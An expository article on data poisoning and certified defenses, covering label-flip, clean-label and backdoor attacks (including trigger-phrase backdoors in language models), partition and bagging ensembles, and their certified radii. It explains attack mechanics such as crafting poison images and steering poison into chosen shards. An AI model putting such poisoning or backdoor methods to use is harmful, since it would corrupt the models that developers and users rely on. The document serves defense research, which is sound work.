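# Robust training and certified defenses against data poisoning

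## Data poisoning and what a certificate guarantees

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts, removes or alters training examples, and the developer trains on the result without knowing which examples are bad. Attackers can do this because developers scrape web pages, log user feedback and buy labels from outside annotators. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that an outsider can put corrupted files on the web and wait for a collection bot to pick them up.

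Some defenses try to find the poisoned examples and delete them. Robust training leaves them in and changes the learning procedure so that a small poisoned subset cannot change the model much. Many robust training methods are supported only by experiments. Certified defenses add a proof that no poisoning within a stated limit could have changed a given result. These proofs use methods such as voting among many separately trained models and differential privacy, a property of training algorithms that limits how much any one example can change the probability of any outcome.

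### How a few examples change a model

The simplest poison is a label flip, where the attacker changes the label of an existing training example but not its input. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) tested this on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. They froze all of a neural network except its last layer, fitted that layer to the Dogfish labels, and counted how many flips it took to change the prediction for each test image separately. For more than 99% of the test images, flipping 23 labels or fewer (about 1.3%) was enough. If the developer fits a linear last layer by least squares, the score of a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the attacker only has to flip the labels with the heaviest weights for that image.

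A targeted misclassification needs no false labels at all. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, picked a test image $t$ that they wanted the model to get wrong and a base image $b$ from the wrong class. They then computed a poison image

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta \, \|x - b\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ gives the network's internal features and $\beta$ sets how closely $p$ must resemble $b$. To a human $p$ looks like $b$ and gets $b$'s label, correctly. To the network it looks like $t$. When the developer retrains the last layer, the decision boundary shifts to put $p$ in its labeled class, and $t$ goes with it. One poison image worked in all 1,099 trials, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The setting did favor the attacker, since the retrained layer had 2,048 weights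 and only 1,801 examples to fit. When the same researchers retrained every layer of a small network, they needed about 50 poison images to reach success rates of up to 60%.

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the experiments of *BadNets* (2017), the attacker pasted a small trigger image onto training photographs of stop signs and relabeled them as speed-limit signs. The trained networks classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. One network made the same error, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough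 to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

These categories overlap. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, planted a backdoor by changing only labels. They changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time. Certificates depend on what the attacker may change, which is separate from the attacker's goal.

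### Counting the poison

Call the clean training set $T$ and the set the developer actually receives $U$. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure the attack by the symmetric difference

$$|T \ominus U| = |T \setminus U| + |U \setminus T|,$$

the number of deletions plus the number of insertions that turn one set into the other. Altering an existing example, whether its input or its label, amounts to deleting the old version and inserting the new one, so it costs two. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, write the budget accordingly as $r_{\text{ins}} + r_{\text{del}} + 2r_{\text{mod}}$. Other certificates use narrower threat models, each with its own unit.

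| What the attacker may do | Unit of the budget | Cost of one label flip |
|---|---|---|
| Insert, delete or alter any examples | Symmetric difference | 2 |
| Alter existing examples only | Altered examples | 1 |
| Change labels only | Label flips | 1 |
| Shift the inputs slightly, as many as desired | Total distance over the whole training set | Not allowed |

Certified radii are hard to compare when they count different changes to the training data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi report median certified radii of 9 and 392, meaning that for half of the test images the prediction is correct and provably survives up to that many changes. The radius of 9 is for their main method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data and takes a vote. This radius counts insertions and deletions, so it covers nine new images, four replaced images, or four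 flipped labels. The radius of 392 is for a variant that counts only label flips. It doesn't cover even one inserted image, because the variant's models share features learned from all the training images and the proof assumes those images are clean.

Budgets for small changes spread over many inputs are even harder to compare. Levine and Feizi discuss a defense by Weber and colleagues whose budget is the Euclidean distance between the clean and altered data, taken over every pixel of every training image. The attacker may change all the images, but on a set of 13,007 handwritten digits the largest certificate allowed a total distortion of only 2 pixels. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack that slightly perturbs every image in a dataset and leaves models trained on it useless. A budget that counts altered examples gives no guarantee against this attack, because the attack alters the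 whole dataset.

### The pointwise certificate

Let $A(T, x)$ be the label that a training procedure $A$ assigns to the input $x$ after training on $T$. A pointwise certificate of radius $\rho$ at $x$ is a proof that

$$A(U, x) = A(T, x) \quad \text{for every } U \text{ with } |T \ominus U| \le \rho,$$

or the same statement with another unit in place of the symmetric difference. The certified radius is the largest $\rho$ for which the proof goes through; the real tolerance may be larger. Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced the term "pointwise" for poisoning defenses and argued for it with decisions such as loans and parole, where a guarantee about the population does little for the one person whose case the attacker has chosen.

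The definition does not involve the true label, so a certified prediction can be wrong. For example, a classifier that ignores its training data and always predicts "dog" has an infinite certified radius at every input.

The definition centers the certificate on the clean set $T$, which the developer does not have. Because distance is symmetric, the developer can compute the certificate around the collected data $U$ instead. The algorithm of Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore takes possibly adversarial labels as its input. Suppose the developer trains on $U$ and computes a radius of 9 for some input. If the attacker made six insertions, the clean set lies at distance 6 from $U$, inside the radius, so training on the clean data would have given the same answer. If the attacker made twelve, the certificate still covers every dataset within 9 of $U$, but the clean set is no longer among them,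 and the certified answer may be the attacker's. The developer cannot determine from $U$ which case holds, and so has to assume a limit on the size of the attack to conclude that clean data would have given the same answer.

Poisoning can reduce an input's certified radius even when the attack stays within budget. An input with a radius of 9 on clean data may have a radius of only 3 after six poisoned insertions, although its prediction has not changed. Published radii are normally the clean ones because, as Chen and colleagues note, researchers in this field commonly run their experiments on unpoisoned data.

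The definition also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker changes the test input as well as the training data, if $x$ is the input with the trigger already on it. A certificate for the stop sign with the Post-it note then guarantees that the poisoned model and the clean model classify that sign, note included, the same way. Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this defeats the backdoor only if the attacker cannot succeed by adding the trigger without poisoning any training data. If the note alone fools a clean model, the attack is an ordinary manipulation of test inputs, and a poisoning certificate does not protect against it. The radius must also be computed for the triggered input, because a large radius for the stop sign without the note guarantees nothing about the sign with it.

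### Guarantees for many inputs at once

Researchers usually summarize pointwise certificates by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a given budget. This measure assumes that the attacker can use the whole budget against each test input separately, with a different poisoned dataset each time. That is the right worst case for an attack on a single input, but it is too pessimistic when the attacker must poison one dataset once and wants to cause as many errors as possible. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) draws the same distinction for models adapted from a few examples.

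A collective certificate bounds the number of predictions that can change under one shared poisoning budget. Suppose one test input's prediction depends on the vote of model 3 in an ensemble and another's depends on model 7. With one insertion the attacker can corrupt either model but not both, so at most one of the two predictions changes, yet the pointwise count excludes both. Chen and colleagues compute the collective certificate with an integer program that chooses which models to corrupt, within the budget, to overturn as many predictions as possible. For 50 models trained on disjoint parts of CIFAR-10 and a budget of 5 in symmetric difference, the pointwise count guaranteed 5,864 correct predictions out of 10,000, and the collective certificate guaranteed 6,147. The exact program is too hard to solve at that size, so they split the test set into groups and add up the worst cases, which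 still gives a valid bound. The collective guarantee applies to the test set as a whole, so it doesn't identify which 6,147 predictions are safe.

A distributional guarantee gives up individual inputs altogether and bounds the average loss on fresh data. The best-known example also used the phrase "certified defense", and this has caused some confusion. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a developer who discards training points outside some feasible set $F$ and then fits a classifier with a convex loss $\ell$. The attacker adds $\epsilon n$ points to $n$ clean ones. For any fixed model $\theta$, the attacker can do no worse than pile all the added points onto the single feasible point where the loss is greatest, which gives

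$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

with $L(\theta; D_c)$ the total loss on the clean data. The minimum of $U$ over all models is an approximate upper bound on the test loss after any such attack. It is approximate because it rests on two assumptions, that training loss on clean data is close to test loss and that discarding clean outliers does little harm.

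Steinhardt and colleagues certified that a filter that knows the true center of each class would keep test error below 7% on a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens, and below 10% on Dogfish, even with 30% added poison. When the filter had to estimate the centers from poisoned data, their attack raised error on the digits to 40% with the same amount of poison. Computing the bound also requires the clean data, so they present it as a way to assess a defense during design, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

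On the same Dogfish dataset, 23 label flips could overturn almost any chosen prediction. The two results do not conflict, because they concern different defenses and different attacks. But they show that even when average error is capped at 10%, an attacker may still be able to choose which test points are misclassified.

### Proofs, attacks and the certified accuracy curve

Researchers turned to proofs because defenses supported only by experiments kept failing. Experiments usually test a defense against known attacks, and a defense can pass because the attacks are weak. For example, Steinhardt and colleagues found that on a dataset of IMDB reviews, adding copies of training examples with the opposite label was ineffective against their filter, but an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense, raised test error from 12% to 23% with 3% poison. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite *Stronger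 Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) to support the point that removing suspicious examples is often not enough against a strong adversary. In 2022, Chen and colleagues wrote that newer attacks had broken most heuristic defenses.

If an attack succeeds with 23 flips and the model has a certificate of radius 10, the model tolerates at least 10 flips and at most 22. Empirical robustness is thus an upper bound that may drop whenever someone finds a better attack, while certified robustness is a lower bound that holds against every attack within the threat model. A model with a small certified radius may still be hard to poison, because the proof may be loose. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested how loose their own certificates were by attacking their defense, and found that the attacks came reasonably close to the certified numbers.

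Papers on certified defenses plot certified accuracy against the poisoning budget. The curve starts near clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on ordinary test data without poisoning, and never rises as the budget grows. The budget at which it crosses 50% is the median certified radius. The starting accuracy matters as much as how far the curve extends, and the two usually trade off. On CIFAR-10, DPA with 50 models starts at 70.16% and has a median radius of 9. With 250 models, it starts at 55.65% and the median falls to 5. With 1,000 models, clean accuracy is 44.52%, so the curve never reaches 50% and there is no median, even though using more models raises the largest radius that any single prediction can have.

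The certified accuracy curve should be compared with the accuracy of a constant classifier, which is 10% at every budget on a balanced ten-class task. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw this baseline in their plots, and on CIFAR-10 their certified accuracy stays above it up to 427 label flips, well beyond the median certified radius of 175. On a balanced two-class task the baseline is 50%, so a constant classifier has an infinite median radius despite having learned nothing, which makes the median radius a poor summary for such tasks.

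## Voting over models trained on disjoint parts of the data

In DPA, Levine and Feizi limit the damage from poisoned examples by training each base model on a separate part of the training set, called a shard, and having the models vote. Only one model trains on each poisoned example, so that example can corrupt at most one vote, whatever it contains. To their knowledge, DPA was the first method to certify individual predictions against arbitrary insertions and deletions of training examples. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, still describe partition-based ensembles as the state of the art for certifying against general poisoning.

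### The vote and its certificate

DPA uses a hash function $h$, a fixed rule that turns a training example into an integer. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. The remainder after dividing this integer by the number of shards $k$ gives the shard, so with 50 shards an image whose pixels sum to 312,407 goes to shard 7. The developer then trains $k$ base models, one per shard. For a test input $x$, let $n_c(x)$ be the number of base models that vote for class $c$. The ensemble returns the class with the most votes, breaking ties in favor of the lower class index.

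Suppose $c$ wins the vote at $x$ after training on $T$. The theorem gives the certified radius

$$\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c(x) - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'}(x) + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ has a lower index than $c$, and 0 otherwise. For every training set $U$ with $|T \ominus U| \le \rho(x)$, the ensemble trained on $U$ also returns $c$.

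The proof is short. Every inserted or deleted example has one hash value, so it changes the contents of one shard. At most $\rho$ shards therefore differ between $T$ and $U$. The other shards hold exactly the same examples, and deterministic training on the same examples produces the same model, which casts the same vote. So at most $\rho$ votes change. In the worst case, all of them move from $c$ to a single rival $c'$, which leaves $c$ with $n_c - \rho$ votes and $c'$ with $n_{c'} + \rho$. The winner survives if

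$$n_c - \rho \;\ge\; n_{c'} + \rho + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]$$

for every rival, and rearranging this gives the formula for the radius. The 2 in the denominator is there because a corrupted model can both take a vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up.

Suppose that in an ensemble of 50 models, 33 vote "dog", 12 vote "cat" and the other five vote for other classes. Ties go to the class with the lower index, which in CIFAR-10 is "cat" rather than "dog", so the radius is $\lfloor (33 - 13)/2 \rfloor = 10$. Ten poisoned insertions could at worst bring the vote to 23 against 22, and "dog" would still win. An eleventh could make it 22 against 23. If "cat" had started with 13 votes, ten insertions could produce a tie at 23, which "cat" would win, so the radius would be 9.

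Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, state the same result in vote shares, where one insertion or deletion shrinks the winner's lead by at most $2/k$.

The proof doesn't depend on the accuracy or architecture of the base models, so the scheme is easy to apply to other kinds of model, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) covers ensembles of language models. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, the shards, the seeds and the training code.

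The radius limits the number of shards whose contents change, so a large attack may change few votes. A thousand poisoned images change at most one vote if they all fall in the same shard, as exact copies of one image do because they have the same hash value. The hash uses the pixel sum and ignores the label, so an image with a flipped label stays in its shard and only one model changes. With this hash, DPA's median radius of 9 on CIFAR-10 covers nine label flips rather than four.

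### Keeping the untouched models the same

The hash value that assigns an example to a shard must depend only on the example itself, not on its position, the size of the dataset or any other example. A developer could easily break the guarantee by accident, for instance by assigning examples to shards 1, 2, 3 and so on in order of arrival. Inserting one example at the top of the list would then move every later example into the next shard, and all $k$ models could change.

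The order of examples within a shard matters too, because stochastic gradient descent can produce a different model from the same examples in a different order. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each shard by pixel values, with the label appended, before training. They also changed the image classifier code they borrowed, which normalized images with constants computed over the whole training set even when it trained on a subset. One poisoned image would have shifted those constants for every base model, so they computed the constants separately on each shard.

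Training also uses random numbers, for the initial weights and for the random cropping of images. Levine and Feizi use each shard's number as a fixed seed, so each base model gets a different one. The proof would also hold if all the models shared one seed, but they would then tend to make the same mistakes. In one experiment with 3,000 models on handwritten digits, distinct seeds raised the accuracy of the vote from 91.60% to 93.90%, even though the individual models were slightly less accurate.

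However, fixed seeds don't always make training reproducible. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms of the library, which Levine and Feizi used. Even on one machine, PyTorch may time several convolution algorithms and choose a different one on the next run. Developers can force deterministic operations, but these are often slower. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), 1,000 nondeterministic training runs of a small network produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Each run took 0.18 seconds, compared with 0.48 seconds using deterministic operations.

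Experiments in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) showed that nondeterminism in low-level libraries can change the trained model as much as a new initialization does. Deterministic settings also do not guarantee the same results on different types of GPU. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different GPUs can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

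Hardware noise during training probably matters more for checking a certificate than for resisting an attack. The certificate compares the developer's ensemble with a hypothetical one trained on clean data. If the noise in one shard's training doesn't depend on what the other shards contain, the proof still holds, because the hypothetical ensemble can be assumed to have the same noise. But an auditor who wants to retrain an untouched shard and get the same votes needs deterministic operations and the same type of GPU.

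### Can the attacker aim at one shard?

The pixel-sum hash lets an attacker choose the shard for each poisoned image. With 50 shards, an attacker can reach any of them by raising a few of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image by a total of at most 49 brightness levels, a change too small to notice. Wang and Feizi write that the pixel sum had confused researchers, some of whom thought attackers could easily poison a specific base model.

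The certificate holds even if the attacker can choose which shards the poisoned examples land in, because the proof already assumes the worst case. It assumes that each poisoned example lands in a different shard, that the model trained on that shard had voted for the winning class, and that one example is enough to switch its vote to the runner-up. Putting all the poisoned examples in one shard would be less effective, since it could change only one vote.

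Choosing which shards the poisoned images land in can still help an attacker whose budget is larger than the certified radius. In the example with 33 votes for "dog" and 12 for "cat", an attacker has to change 11 models' votes from "dog" to "cat". Suppose ten poisoned images in a shard are enough to change its model's vote and two are not. An attacker with 110 images who can choose their shards would put ten into each of 11 shards and win. If the attacker couldn't choose, the images would spread over all 50 shards, about two in each, and the attack would probably fail.

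Wang and Feizi take this ability away with a random weighted sum. The developer picks a large prime $p$, draws a random weight $W_i$ between 0 and $p - 1$ for each input dimension $i$, and computes

$$h_W(X) = \sum_i W_i X_i \pmod p.$$

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can't work out where an image will go. The developer therefore has to keep the weights secret or draw them after collecting the data.

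The random weights also make it very unlikely that two different inputs share a hash value. Two different images differ in at least one pixel, and once the developer has drawn all the other weights, only one of the $p$ possible values for that pixel's weight would make the two sums equal. The probability that the two images collide is therefore at most $1/p$. Wang and Feizi used the first prime above $2^{48}$ and two independent sets of weights. For a training set of 1,281,167 images, the probability of even one collision is then about $10^{-17}$, and they found none. Without collisions, the developer can sort the examples by hash value, which is faster than comparing images pixel by pixel.

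### Sharing features when only labels can be poisoned

Base models trained on small shards are weak. If the attacker can only change labels, the inputs are trustworthy, so Levine and Feizi's Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA) trains each base model on the entire training set without labels, plus the labels from its own shard.

Taken literally, this would mean training $k$ models on the full dataset. Levine and Feizi instead train one feature extractor on the unlabeled images with self-supervised methods, then fit a small classifier on its features for each shard. On CIFAR-10, the feature extractor was an 18-layer network trained for 1,000 passes over the data, and each shard's classifier was linear. A label flip cannot change the shared features, so it still affects only one vote. The formula for the radius is the same as in DPA, but the radius is measured in label flips.

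With trusted inputs, the developer can also form better shards by sorting all the images and dealing them out to the shards in turn. This is safe because a label flip does not add, remove or move any image. Dealing gives shards of nearly equal size, whereas hashing leaves some larger than others. Equal shards are better on average because a model usually loses more from missing examples than it gains from the same number of extra ones. On 60,000 handwritten digits with 3,000 shards, dealing raised the median radius from 606 label flips to 645. On CIFAR-10 it made little difference.

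Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case of this idea by classifying handwritten ones and sevens with 13,007 training images split into 13,007 shards, so each base model had one labeled image. They first grouped the images into two clusters without using the labels. Each base model then voted for its image's label if the test image was in the same cluster, and for the other digit if it wasn't. The ensemble was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training set. The clustering had already separated the digits, so the labels were needed only to match each cluster to a digit, and thousands of them gave the same match. On the same task, the randomized smoothing certificate of Rosenfeld and colleagues stayed below 70% certified accuracy at budgets of up to 2,000 flips.

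### How many shards

The largest possible radius is $k/2$, which requires a unanimous vote. More shards raise this ceiling, but each base model gets fewer examples, becomes less accurate and disagrees more with the others. In Levine and Feizi's 2020 results, this trade-off differed considerably between MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes). The median radius in the table counts insertions and deletions for DPA and label flips for SS-DPA.

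| Dataset and method | Shards $k$ | Examples per shard (average) | Accuracy of one base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DPA | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST, DPA | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB, DPA | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
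| GTSRB, DPA | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples. On MNIST, base models trained on 20 images each were right only about half the time, but their vote was 93% accurate because the wrong votes were spread over many classes. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 shards raised the largest possible certified radius from 25 to 125 but lowered the median radius. An average test image got 28 of 50 correct votes with the smaller ensemble and 88 of 250 with the larger one, which left the correct class much less room for a lead. Even with 50 shards, the vote was only about 14 points more accurate than a single base model. If the models made independent errors, a large ensemble whose members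 are right more than half the time would almost always be right, so base models trained on different photographs evidently fail on many of the same test images.

Certified robustness also varies widely around the median from one test image to another. Wang and colleagues report that DPA correctly certifies more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 insertions or deletions, and about 34% against 20.

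SS-DPA benefits much more than plain DPA from additional shards. With 50 shards on CIFAR-10, its median radius was 25 label flips, the maximum possible, so at least half of the test images had a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote, and only more shards could raise the median. Using 1,000 shards raised it to 392 flips, compared with the previous best of 175 by Rosenfeld and colleagues, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points. The shared features explain the difference from plain DPA. At 1,000 shards, a base model with 50 labels and shared features was 75.83% accurate, compared with 23.20% for one trained on 50 images alone.

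Anything that helps a model learn from fewer examples therefore increases the certified radius. Traffic signs vary a lot in lighting, and a small shard may contain no dark photographs of a given sign. When Levine and Feizi evened out the brightness distribution of each image before training, clean accuracy with 50 shards rose from 89.20% to 91.84% and the median certified radius rose from 20 to 23.

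Where data is scarce, there may be no good choice of $k$. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. If the attacker can poison both the labels and the links between nodes, their sparsity typically limits $k$ to about 10, which left hardly any certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link. Partitioning can also reduce accuracy when data is abundant. Wang and Feizi found that accuracy fell with only three shards on a 1,000-class set of more than a million small photographs.

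For a fixed task, though, a larger dataset allows more shards of the same size. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) uses a method inspired by DPA to prove that if a class of models is learnable from clean data, it remains learnable with certificates as long as the attacker's budget $b$ grows more slowly than the number of training examples $m$. This is plausible because, with $k = \sqrt{bm}$ shards for example, the number of shards outgrows the budget as $m$ grows, and the number of examples in each shard also grows.

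Training takes a moderate amount of computation. On one GPU, the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total and the 3,000 MNIST models about 13.5 hours, and the developer can train them in parallel. Prediction adds computation for as long as the models are in use, because every test input has to go through all $k$ of them.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether $k$ needs to be large. The DPA certificate counts a base model as lost as soon as one poisoned example enters its shard, although many models would withstand more. For label flips, they calculate how many it would take to turn each base model's vote to each class, then find the combination with the fewest flips that changes the ensemble's prediction. They applied this to infinitely wide neural networks, whose behavior has a closed form, using the same CIFAR-10 features as SS-DPA. Among correctly classified images, the median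 radius was 219 flips with ten shards and 173 with 1,000. Counting votes alone over ten models could never certify more than five flips.

They also certified some predictions of a single unsplit model against up to 1,000 flips, while SS-DPA with 1,000 shards can certify at most 500 by construction. Splitting the data can thus waste robustness that the base model already has. But their certificates are exact only in the limit of infinite width. They also cover only label flips, not inserted images, so the result doesn't show that DPA could work with fewer shards against general poisoning.

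## Voting over models trained on random samples of the data

DPA assigns each training example to one shard by a fixed rule. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a similar guarantee for random samples. Bagging (bootstrap aggregating) is an ensemble method developed in the 1990s to improve accuracy. Each base model trains on $k$ examples drawn at random from the training set with replacement, so the same example can appear more than once. (In this section $k$ is the number of examples per model, not the number of models.) If only a few training examples are poisoned, most samples contain none of them, and most base models vote as they would without the attack.

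Jia and colleagues define the ensemble's prediction for a test input $x$ as the label $j$ with the largest $p_j$, the probability that a base model trained on a random sample of $k$ training examples gives $x$ that label. This amounts to a vote over every possible sample. With 60,000 training examples and $k = 100$, there are about $10^{478}$ possible samples, too many to train a model on each, so the developer has to estimate the probabilities from a much smaller number of models.

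### From overlapping samples to a radius

Suppose the clean set $T$ has $n$ examples, the received set $U$ has $n'$, and they share $m$. Jia and colleagues measure the size of the attack as $\max(n, n') - m$, which counts each insertion, deletion or alteration of an example as one.

A random sample from $T$ contains only shared examples with probability $(m/n)^k$, and one from $U$ with probability $(m/n')^k$. Any other sample from $T$ contains an example that the attacker removed, and any other sample from $U$ contains a poisoned example, so none of these samples can come from both datasets.

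Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the winning label and the runner-up after training on $T$. The developer knows how often the models vote for each label but not which samples produce which votes, so the proof has to assume the worst arrangement. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies it. Among all rules that accept a sample from $T$ with a given probability, the rule that accepts samples from $U$ least often starts with the samples that are likeliest under $T$ relative to $U$. Here "accept" means that the trained model votes for the winner. In the worst case, then, the winner's votes come first from the samples containing removed examples, and all those votes vanish under $U$. Only the rest come from shared samples. Each shared sample has probability $1/n^k$ under $T$ and $1/n'^k$ under $U$, so the winner's new probability satisfies

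$$p_1' \;\ge\; \left(\frac{n}{n'}\right)^k \left[\,p_1 - 1 + \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^k\right].$$

The runner-up does best if every sample that contains a poisoned example votes for it:

$$p_2' \;\le\; \left(\frac{n}{n'}\right)^k p_2 + 1 - \left(\frac{m}{n'}\right)^k.$$

The prediction survives if the lower bound for the winner exceeds the upper bound for the runner-up. Rearranged, and without two rounding terms smaller than $1/n^k$, the condition for a budget of $r$ is

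$$\left(\frac{n'}{n}\right)^k - 2\left(\frac{\max(n,n') - r}{n}\right)^k + 1 \;<\; p_1 - p_2$$

for every $n'$ between $n - r$ and $n + r$. The certified radius is the largest $r$ that satisfies it.

If the attacker only alters existing examples, $n' = n$ and the condition becomes much simpler:

$$2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^k\right] < p_1 - p_2.$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a sample contains at least one poisoned example. The factor of 2 appears for the same reason as in DPA. Solving for $r$ gives

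$$r^* = \left\lceil n\left(1 - \sqrt[k]{1 - \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}}\right) - 1 \right\rceil.$$

With 60,000 training examples, $k = 100$, and a gap of 0.8 between the top two probabilities, the formula gives a radius of 305. If 305 examples are altered, 39.9% of samples contain at least one of them, which can shrink the 80-point gap by at most 79.9 points. With 306, the possible loss is just over 80 points and the proof fails.

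Inserting or deleting examples is a weaker attack than altering the same number. In this example, the radius would be 353 if the attacker could only insert examples and 957 if they could only delete them, since a deletion takes some votes from the winner but doesn't create any samples that vote for the runner-up. Within the certifiable range, altering examples is the worst case even when the attacker can combine all three, so the radius of 305 holds for any mixture. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the certified accuracy curves for altered examples and for arbitrary attacks coincide.

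Smaller samples are less likely to contain poison. With $k = 30$ and the same gap, the radius would rise to about 1,000, but a model trained on 30 examples is less accurate, so the gap usually shrinks. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about $0.69\,n/k$, or 414 for $k = 100$.

### Estimating the vote shares

To estimate the probabilities, the developer draws $N$ random samples, trains a model on each, and counts the votes for each test input. If 650 of 1,000 models vote for a label, its true probability is probably close to 0.65, but it could be lower, and a radius computed from 0.65 could then be too large. Jia and colleagues therefore use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which bound the probability behind a count with at least a stated level of confidence. They replace $p_1$ in the formula with a lower bound for the winner and $p_2$ with an upper bound for the runner-up. If the lower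 bound isn't above the upper bound, the algorithm abstains.

The same $N$ models classify every test input. Jia and colleagues divide the total failure probability $\alpha$ equally among the inputs and then among the classes. With $\alpha = 0.001$, 10,000 test images and ten classes, each bound is allowed a failure probability of $10^{-8}$. Their theorem guarantees that the chance of one or more incorrect radii in the test set is at most $\alpha$.

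This probability is over the developer's random draws. If the developer repeated the whole procedure many times, at most one run in 1,000 would produce any radius that is too large. This does not mean that the attacker succeeds on 0.1% of images. The guarantee holds only if the attacker does not know the draws when choosing the poison, so a developer who publishes the random seed before collecting the data loses the guarantee.

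The number of models limits the certified radius, especially when the vote is close. Suppose 650 of 1,000 models vote for one label and 350 for another, with $n = 60{,}000$ and $k = 100$. If these shares were exact, the gap of 0.30 would give a radius of 97. With the confidence level above, the lower bound for the winner is about 0.56 and the gap is about 0.12, so the radius drops to about 38. Training 10,000 models with the same vote shares would raise it to about 78.

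The radius shrinks less when the vote is unanimous. From 1,000 unanimous models the developer can conclude only that the winner's probability is at least 0.982, which lowers the largest possible radius from 414 to 393. With 100 models it is 241, and with 26 or fewer the algorithm would always abstain. The value of $\alpha$ matters much less than $N$. Jia and colleagues found that certified accuracy was relatively insensitive to $\alpha$.

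Rose and Oprea (2026) trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. They list the need for thousands of base models as a limitation and suggest looking for base learners whose average vote can be computed in closed form.

### Whether the radius could be larger

Jia and colleagues also proved that their radius is tight if nothing is assumed about how the base models learn. For any budget above the radius, there is a learning algorithm with the same bounds on its label probabilities, and a poisoned training set within that budget, for which the original label loses or ties. The theorem requires that the two bounds sum to at most 1, that the other classes can share the remaining probability without any of them becoming more likely than the runner-up, and that the rounding terms are zero.

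The proof constructs this learning algorithm from the worst case, so it votes for the winner on every sample that contains a removed example and for the runner-up on every sample that contains a poisoned one. A neural network trained on 100 images, one of them poisoned, probably wouldn't behave like this. Rose and Oprea call it pessimistic to assume that a single poisoned example in a sample compromises the model. The theorem therefore shows that a larger certificate would need extra information, such as how much a particular learner changes when one example does, or a limit on how far the attacker can alter each example. It does not show that an attacker can defeat a real bagged ensemble just beyond its certified radius.

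Rose and Oprea derived certificates differently, by bounding statistical distances between the random samples drawn from the clean and poisoned sets. For attackers who replace examples, they obtained exactly the same radius.

### Results on digits and photographs

On MNIST, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 small convolutional networks on 100 random images each. The certified accuracy was 91.1% against an attacker who can arbitrarily insert, delete or alter up to 100 images. With 100 such changes, about 15% of the samples contain poison, so a prediction needs an estimated gap of about 0.31 to be certified.

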